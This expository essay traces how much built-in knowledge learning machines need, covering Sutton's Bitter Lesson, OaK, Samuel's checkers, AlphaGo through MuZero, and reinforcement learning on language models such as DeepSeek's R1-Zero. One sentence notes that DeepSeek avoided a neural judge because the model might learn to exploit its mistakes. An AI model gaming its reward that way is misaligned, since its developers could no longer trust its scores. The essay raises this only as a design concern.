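Sutton predicted that nobody would build very large knowledge systems unless the systems could check themselves. Large language models, which learn to predict text that people wrote, seem to refute him on size, because they hold far more knowledge than any team could monitor. His argument is stronger on maintenance. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that people keep these models correct by doing a lot of further training and then freezing the result.

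### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued more broadly that, throughout the history of AI, researchers have kept trying to build their knowledge into machines. He wrote that this always helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from search and learning, which can use ever more computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In a speech-recognition contest that the US defence agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

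The argument relies on computing getting cheaper. If its price halves every 18 months, the same money buys about ten times as much after five years and a hundred times as much after ten. Suppose a hand-written rule lets a chess program play just as well while searching a tenth as many positions. In five years, a rival without the rule could match that program's present strength on the same budget. But the program with the rule can use cheaper computers too, so it should still be ahead.

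Sutton's argument therefore also depends on the claim that hand-built knowledge makes it harder to use more computing power. He accepts that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but says that in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and the added knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it scale badly. His examples make this plausible, but he chose cases in which methods with built-in knowledge lost, so they can't show how often such knowledge stays useful.

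He also thinks designers should leave out what people know because the world is endlessly complex, and should build in only methods that can find and capture that complexity. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he wrote, and he thinks building in people's discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

### Learning beyond human data

Large language models fit the lesson only partly. In the podcast, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example, because they use enormous computing power but depend on a finite supply of human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, argued that agents would come to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, because such data can improve as the agent does. They pointed to AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about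 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more.

They also wrote that progress from human data alone was slowing. Models that start from human text have kept improving quickly since then, but their developers also use reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this improvement what human data could achieve alone.

Silver and Sutton's strongest argument is that if an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Samuel's checkers program avoided this limit because it learned from the results of games. The limit applies where somebody's opinion is the final score, so Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured consequences.

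Imitating human reasoning carries a similar risk. Silver and Sutton imagine that an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world, and an agent that can't run such tests may repeat the errors in the reasoning it learned from.

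Knowledge can also go out of date. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, described people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. They can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. A language model with frozen weights can use new information in its current input, as Javed acknowledged, but that information doesn't change the weights.

Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis gives a general reason to keep learning. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it does best to fit them to the part of the world it is in. For example, a vacuum that can remember the dirt patterns of only five of a building's fifty rooms will clean better if it learns new patterns whenever it changes floors than if it stores one average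 for the whole building.

### An agent that sets its own subproblems

Sutton calls his design for such an agent OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as "drive forward until you touch a wall". The knowledge consists of predictions about what will happen if the agent follows an option to its end. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, which the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute published as Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he gave five steps that the agent keeps repeating. For a robot vacuum, they might go like this:

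1. It combines sensor readings into a new feature, such as steady light pressure on the left bumper, which happens to occur along walls.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, in this case a way to reach a wall and stay beside it.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the vacuum will end up and how much dirt it will collect on the way.
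5. It plans with the model, for instance by comparing "follow the wall to the door" with "cross the room".

If the vacuum sends ten commands a second to its wheels and needs twenty seconds to reach the door, planning with options replaces 200 predictions with one. Later features can build on earlier ones, so no engineer has to list the useful concepts in advance. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton compared this to a baby who goes from toy to toy and tries to make each one do something again (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). He thinks the core of such an agent could fit into "something like five pages of code".

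The designer would still choose the body, the available actions and the reward, and would also have to write a rule for ranking features, because the agent can't pursue a subproblem for every possible feature. Twenty on-off sensor readings already have more than a million possible combinations. The ranking rule strongly influences which concepts the agent learns, even though nobody specifies those concepts directly.

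The main obstacle is that neural networks struggle to learn continually. When a network trains on one new example, the correction can damage weights that store older knowledge, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. After long training, a network may also lose its ability to learn anything new. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate step size for each weight. In the example of the two rooms, a step size of one half discarded half of the old estimate at every visit. A step size of 0.001 would discard only a thousandth, which suits knowledge that rarely needs changing.

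He would combine this with continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. It normally starts from random weights and adds no randomness later. Continual backprop keeps introducing new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which are useful. The new units are blind variations in Campbell's sense, though the training that follows is not blind. Sutton told the MIT audience that the field doesn't have reliable continual learning yet, and that this was the main reason he couldn't show OaK working at large scale.

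### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton each started a company to pursue these ideas. Silver's company, London-based Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pretraining. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power.

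Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, reported on September 7 that Ineffable Intelligence had no product, so the best evidence for its approach is still its staff's earlier work. Three of the new hires had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. But AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so it didn't learn everything from experience.

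Sutton left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's company, and founded Oak Lab with Javed in July 2026. In *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Nichols (2026) reported that they hope to build an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed said this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton is counting on a hundredfold improvement in ten years, so today the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts. Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better. Their main published result on the problem, continual backprop, came before the company.

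The two companies want to remove different parts of the designer's work. Silver plans to train agents in simulated worlds, according to Constantin, so somebody has to build those worlds or specify how to generate them. Sutton and Javed object to relying on simulators that people write. Javed said that engineers who train a self-driving car in a simulator have to compare the simulator with the road, correct it and train the car again. He wants the agent to learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. He does not object to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning in use, whereas Ineffable's investors say the company will do none.

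### Brooks on where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to *The Bitter Lesson* within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He objected that people had moved their work elsewhere and that Sutton had stopped counting it. His first example was the convolutional network, a kind of vision system that Sutton had praised for its lack of built-in knowledge.

Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image. On the 28-by-28 grid of the handwriting example, a layer that connects every point to every point of an equally large layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, while a convolution with a single 3-by-3 filter has nine. The designer builds in the assumption that a short vertical stroke means the same thing wherever it appears. Brooks thought it pedantic and very expensive to make a network learn this.

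Brooks also mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they can recognize red in different light. Brooks argued that if engineers collected millions more labelled images until the network learned about colour, they would be building in the knowledge through the labels. People also choose a suitable network for each problem and design special chips to run it. He wanted researchers to count everything that goes into a solution, including human ingenuity. The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a related objection to the claim that AlphaZero had started from nothing.

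Brooks is right that somebody does this work, but some of it is more reusable. A convolution helps a machine recognise stop signs, handwriting and tumours, even if its designer knows nothing about tumours, whereas a rule about red octagons helps only with stop signs. Sutton can accept every item on Brooks's list and still prefer contributions that apply to many problems.

Later research shows that the advantage of convolution depends on the amount of training data. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into patches and gave them to a network with much less built-in knowledge of images. After training on about 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. The network could learn what designers used to build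 in, as Sutton would have predicted, but people had to collect many more images and pay for the training, as Brooks would have predicted.

Built-in knowledge can still be the cheaper choice. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without neural networks for ARC-AGI-2, a test in which each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule. An evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, looks for a short program that fits the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Large commercial models solve far more puzzles but cost far more to run. When Case and Danger's program was combined with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest, the pair reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger take the result as a reason to combine the two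 approaches, not to give up neural networks.

### What animals are born with

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour depends on wiring that evolved and is passed on through the genome, because animals have too little time to learn most of what they do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

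The human genome is too small to hold a full list of the brain's wiring. It has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with perhaps a thousand connections each. Singling out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. At 9 bits per connection, its list would need 63,000 bits, which would easily fit in its genome of about 2 × 10⁸ bits.

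For larger animals, evolution had to find compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours general wiring patterns that the animal can reuse. The wiring details missing from the genome need not be learned, because a rule such as "connect to the nearest hundred cells of this type" can determine billions of connections, much as a short description of AlphaZero's training determines megabytes of weights. Zador's calculation limits the length of the inborn description but does not determine how much of an animal's competence comes from it.

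The figures still make a useful comparison with Sutton's five pages of code. At 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, five pages hold 120,000 bits. If only 1% of the genome shapes the brain's inborn circuits, that is 500 times as much. Evolution had no need to find the shortest workable program, so Sutton may yet be right. A machine in a laboratory can perhaps start with less than a colt, which has to run from predators on its first day, because the machine has more time.

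In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked how machines could get the kind of head start that evolution gives animals. A newborn zebra follows its mother within minutes, and he doubted that it could learn to do so by twitching its muscles at random. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, but machines can be pretrained on the large amount of text on the internet. Karpathy called this "our crappy evolution", a way to give a network useful weights before it learns by reinforcement. He accepted that animals don't learn this way, and he saw AlphaZero's success as weak evidence about the real world because Go is simple and closed.

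A machine's starting point can determine whether it learns from rewards at all. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions in a row, each with ten options and one right answer, and the machine is rewarded only if it gets all 20 right. A machine that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward to learn from. If imitating people gives it a 50% chance of getting each decision right, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

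The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put much the same view to Sutton, who rejected it. Sutton replied that a prior has to be prior to actual knowledge, and that predicting what a person would say is not knowledge of what to do. His objection is too sweeping, because people write a great deal about the results of their actions, in repair manuals for example. The objection is stronger where all the writers share an error. Evolution also differs from text prediction in that it selected by consequences.

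Sutton doesn't object to giving a machine a head start. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects people to copy an experienced robot and let each copy go on learning. The copies would start with an enormous amount of prior knowledge from another machine's experience, whereas Karpathy's head start would come from people. An experiment could compare the two by measuring how much experience each agent needs to learn a new task, and which performs better after both have had a great deal of experience.

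### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner could not generalise without an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996 in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. According to the theorem, no bias is better than any other on average over all possible worlds.

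Suppose a flat has three rooms, each either dusty (1) or clean (0), which gives eight possible combinations. A vacuum has inspected the bedroom and the hall and must predict the state of the kitchen. One learner always predicts that the kitchen matches the hall, and another always predicts the opposite.

| Bedroom (seen) | Hall (seen) | Kitchen (unseen) | "Same as the hall" | "Opposite of the hall" |
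|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight flats, and a more sophisticated one would do no better. Whatever the vacuum has found in the other rooms, exactly two flats match it, one with a dusty kitchen and one with a clean one, so any prediction is right in one of the two. More data doesn't help, because even if the flat had a thousand rooms and the vacuum had inspected 999, the last could still be dusty or clean.

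The result changes if some flats are more common than others. Suppose that the two flats whose rooms are all alike have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. "Same as the hall" is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and its opposite with probability 1/3. The vacuum might have learned from other flats that rooms tend to be alike, but it could only apply this here by assuming that new flats resemble old ones, and learning from data always requires some assumption made beforehand.

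### One weak bias for many tasks

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) rejects the view that the theorem means every problem needs its own specially designed learner. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of those worlds have no pattern. For example, a thousand yes-or-no labels can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists, but there are fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ descriptions of 900 bits or less, so fewer than one list in 2⁹⁹ can be shortened by even a tenth. Yet people routinely find patterns in real data that allow such shortening, which suggests that the real world is one of the rare, simple ones.

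If so, a learner that prefers simple explanations has an advantage on many problems at once. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models tend to generate simple sequences even before training, when their weights are random. They recommend a flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity, and show that one algorithm can make some of the choices that people used to make for each problem, such as how large a model to use.

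This is good support for Sutton's hope that a few general methods will achieve a great deal, but it doesn't show how quickly they will do so. The network that read images as patches worked well without convolution only after training on many more images. A preference for simplicity also wouldn't be enough for a newborn zebra to learn to stand before a lion arrives.

People on both sides accept that a learner needs some bias, so they are arguing about how specific it should be. A more specific bias reduces the experience a learner needs if it is right, but can mislead the learner if it is wrong or goes out of date. Much of the answer depends on how hard or harmful it is to gather experience, since a walking robot can't go through a million failures undamaged, as a chess program can.

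They also disagree about who or what should find the bias. Sutton objects chiefly to people putting in their own discoveries. The inborn wiring Zador describes is very specific, but evolution found it through search. A machine could therefore have much built-in knowledge that no person worked out, and researchers have begun to let machines search for learning rules. Brooks would want to know who designed the search and what resources it used.

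## Programs that learn games and mathematics against a fixed checker

Testing how much knowledge a machine needs at the start is easiest when it can practise millions of times and always find out whether it succeeded. Board games and formal mathematics allow this because each has a checker, a fixed procedure that decides whether a result is right. In a game the checker is the rules, and in mathematics it can be a program that inspects proofs. Since the 1950s, researchers in these fields have removed one human input after another and measured how well the machine did without it.

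### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) records in detail what he built into the checkers program that he and Wiener argued about. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards, assuming its opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. The scoring formula, which Samuel called a polynomial, was mostly a weighted sum of features. For example, if mobility has a value of +2 and a weight of 4, and control of the centre has a value of −1 and a weight of 2, the position scores 4 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 6.

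Samuel wanted the program to find the weights, but he had no list of correct scores to give it. He relied on the fact that a crude formula matters less the further ahead a program looks. The program saved its score for a position and, a turn later, compared it with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the saved score was 6 and the later one 10, the first had probably been too low. The program tracked how well the sign of each feature matched the direction of the error, and set the weights from those correlations. After an error like this one, features that had counted in the program's favour, such as mobility, tended to gain weight, and features that had counted against it tended to lose some.

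Samuel mentions in a footnote that this method has a loophole. A program that only has to make its earlier and later scores agree could do so by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He closed the loophole by fixing one feature himself, the advantage in pieces. The sign of that feature also determined which game the program played. With the sign reversed, it would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would have made it better at giving its pieces away.

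The program practised against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's formula. After Alpha failed to win three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes could no longer improve the formula. Samuel had supplied 38 features besides the piece advantage. The program used 16 at a time and replaced poor predictors of errors with features from the reserve.

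Samuel's checkers program played extremely poorly in its first seven games. By the end of 28 games, people described it as a better-than-average player, though it still couldn't win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Its learning was also erratic, so Samuel made it bring in new features a quarter as often and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel attributed the steadier results mostly to his changes, though a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha part of the time.

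Arthur Samuel reported that a program could learn to play checkers better than its author in 8 or 10 hours, given "only the rules of the game, a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features. The sense of direction came partly from a small discount on distant results, which made the program finish a won game instead of moving aimlessly. Several early attempts at learning had failed without it.

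Samuel refused to give his checkers program standard openings, but he couldn't get it to invent its own features for scoring positions. His attempts to score positions without the usual concepts of checkers all failed. He couldn't define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, and he had found a few useful features more or less by accident. So he supplied many overlapping features and hoped that they covered everything important.

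Samuel knew of another approach, in which a randomly connected network would learn from rewards and punishments. He thought it could lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks of 1959 were far too small. By 1992, the backgammon program TD-Gammon was using a neural network whose internal units partly replaced features like Samuel's. Its first version received only a plain description of the board and became about as good as the best earlier programs. Gerald Tesauro of IBM, who wrote the program, then made it stronger by adding features designed by people.

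### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, still relied heavily on human knowledge. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. The network chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time, and then improved by self-play. A second network estimated who would win. The inputs included features that people had designed, such as whether a player could capture stones in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board.

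A tree search used both networks to choose moves. It repeatedly followed possible lines of play from the current position, at each point picking the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × prior × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

where the prior is the probability that the first network gives the move and c is a constant that controls exploration. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and c is 1. Move A has an average result of 0.55, a prior of 0.6 and 90 visits, so its total is about 0.62. Move B has an average of only 0.30, a prior of 0.4 and ten visits, but its total is about 0.66. The search tries B next, because it has tested B so little.

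In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind's staff calculated that the network trained on human games gave AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo therefore played the move because of its search and its own experience, despite what it had learned from people.

AlphaGo Zero removed the human games and the hand-designed features. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it received only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it was. Its single network started with random weights and produced both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner. After each game, training reduced

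(result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (search's share of visits × log of network's probability)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term made the network better at predicting winners. The second made its first guess about a move resemble the choice it reached after searching, so that the next search started from a better guess. If it predicted 0.2 and then won, which counts as 1, the first term was 0.64.

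After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat a much stronger successor of that version by 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Zero's engineers had also improved the network design, so these scores do not isolate the effect of removing human games. A closer comparison used the same type of network trained on expert games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-play program became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

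AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, which gave it eight training examples for each position. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack it. In *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used almost the same settings for all three games and trained a separate network for each. AlphaZero won 155 and lost six of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading program whose scoring formula people had tuned for years. It won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and, even without the extra examples from symmetry, 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

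AlphaZero also found features for itself, which Samuel's program could not do. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that researchers could read human concepts such as king safety from the activity inside its chess network, though nobody had supplied those concepts. Some of AlphaZero's concepts were new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted patterns from AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters, who all then solved more puzzles based on those patterns.

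AlphaZero's search still used the exact rules to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero removed the rules from the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes its three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second uses that list and a possible action to predict the next list and the immediate reward. The third uses a list to predict good actions and the final result. Training compares these predictions with what happens in real play. The lists need not describe a legal board, as long as they lead to useful predictions.

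MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, for which earlier planning programs had no usable set of rules. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score across the games was 2,041%. The real rules still determined which moves it could make in an actual game and whether it had won.

| Program | Human input removed | Main result | What people still supplied |
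|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A hand-written scoring formula | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | Expert games, Go features, rules, search, win signal |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games and Go features | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee | Board encoding, symmetry, rules, search, win signal |
| AlphaZero | Go's symmetry and most tuning for each game | 155 wins and six losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish | Board encodings, rules, search, win signal |
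| MuZero | The rules inside the search | AlphaZero's level at chess, and 57 Atari games | Input encodings, available actions, search, win signal or score |

A program that learns by playing copies of itself can fail to learn how to handle positions that those copies rarely reach. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a strong Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones that it failed to defend. Amateurs can easily beat this opponent, but a strong amateur learned its trick and used it to beat top Go programs. The rules of Go implied the right replies to the trick, but KataGo had not learned them.

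### Whether the remaining parts are innate knowledge

Marcus (2018) argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that these programs support the case for innate knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in the procedure for searching a tree of possible moves, as well as convolution and the rules and symmetries of Go. Marcus thought that less tidy problems would need more innate machinery, including ways to represent objects, places, causes and individuals that persist over time.

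The search contributed a great deal. In DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search, while its network scored 3,055 when it played its first choice without search. On the Elo scale, each 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the gap of 2,130 means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. The search also supplied the improved moves that the network learned to imitate, so AlphaGo Zero would have needed a different way to learn without it.

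AlphaZero and MuZero are a partial reply to Marcus, because they did without two items on his list. AlphaZero worked without the symmetries, and MuZero worked without the rules inside the search. The same search also worked for chess, Go and Atari, so it contained little knowledge about any particular game. This is the kind of general method that the Bitter Lesson recommends.

Chess programs can't test Marcus's prediction about less tidy problems, because they never have to learn that a knight hidden behind another piece still exists.

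### Language models that learn from checked answers

A language model needs pretraining on human text before it can earn any rewards for solving mathematics problems. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much a pretrained model could learn from checked answers alone. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a model called R1-Zero, which was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, before reinforcement learning began.

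Companies usually show a model many worked solutions before this stage, but DeepSeek left them out. It gave the model a question and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. A program rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in the right place and for giving a correct final answer or code that passed a set of tests. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge, because the model might have learned to exploit that network's mistakes.

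For each question, R1-Zero wrote a group of answers, and training compared each one with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the other three score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the right answer more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

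During reinforcement learning, the model's share of correct answers on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when it answered each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer. It learned to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, though nobody had shown it examples of this during that training. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek brought back some worked examples, partly to make the text more readable.

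The base model may already have been able to check its own answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek's base model sometimes reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning. People write "wait, that's wrong" in many online discussions, so a model trained to predict human text could learn to do the same.

People still had to supply R1-Zero's questions and correct answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used neither in *Absolute Zero*, where one model both sets problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns 3 into 7. The model may have to predict the program's output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write a program that turns 3 into 7 and 5 into 11. A computer runs the code to check the answer.

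The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. The reward is 1 minus its success rate, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves in two out of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one it always solves earns nothing. Ashby had pointed out that a search learns little if nearly every signal is "reject". This rule discourages the model from setting problems where every attempt gets the same signal, although it rewards problems the model rarely solves more than those it solves half the time.

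Zhao and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter programming model. Its average score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Overall, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. But "zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and people had chosen the three types of problem and the reward rule.

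### Whether this training adds abilities

A higher score does not show whether a model has learned something new or has become more reliable at something it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts is right.

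If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| | Problem 1, chance per attempt | Problem 2, chance per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually solved more problems. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mostly made a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. A model trained instead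 on a stronger model's written reasoning could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), supports their conclusion for one family of models. Rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by 21 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from skills the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

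Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. When they counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at large numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so luck explains only part of their result.

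Longer training may also have different effects. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) of Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model nearly always solved some puzzles that the base model had failed on every attempt. Such gains were rarer in mathematics, where the base model was already strong.

In a more controlled experiment, reported in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names so that the model couldn't have read about them online. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then enabled it to carry out longer chains than any it had trained on. Learning to imitate correct solutions did not have this effect.

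Part of this dispute is about how many attempts a model can take before a solution no longer counts as "already within reach". A base language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it could produce every proof in a library. In the same sense, a player who moves at random can already play like AlphaZero, though it almost never will. Training that made such unlikely successes reliable would clearly add an ability in practice. But the base model could solve many of the problems that Yue and colleagues studied within a few hundred attempts, so for those problems it is fairer to say that training brought out an ability the model already had.

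The same learning rule can produce both kinds of result. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only about a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, so training at first improves mostly what the model can already do. But skills it gains on easier problems may let it solve harder ones, and then it can start to learn from those too.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

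Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" faced a much harder test than checkers in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the hypothesis, posed in 1859, as the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

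The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before, but mathematicians can predict how common primes are on average. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that such errors grow only a little faster than the square root of the number counted up to, which for a million is 1,000. Mathematicians usually state it as the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

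In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it drew on decades of human research to raise the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

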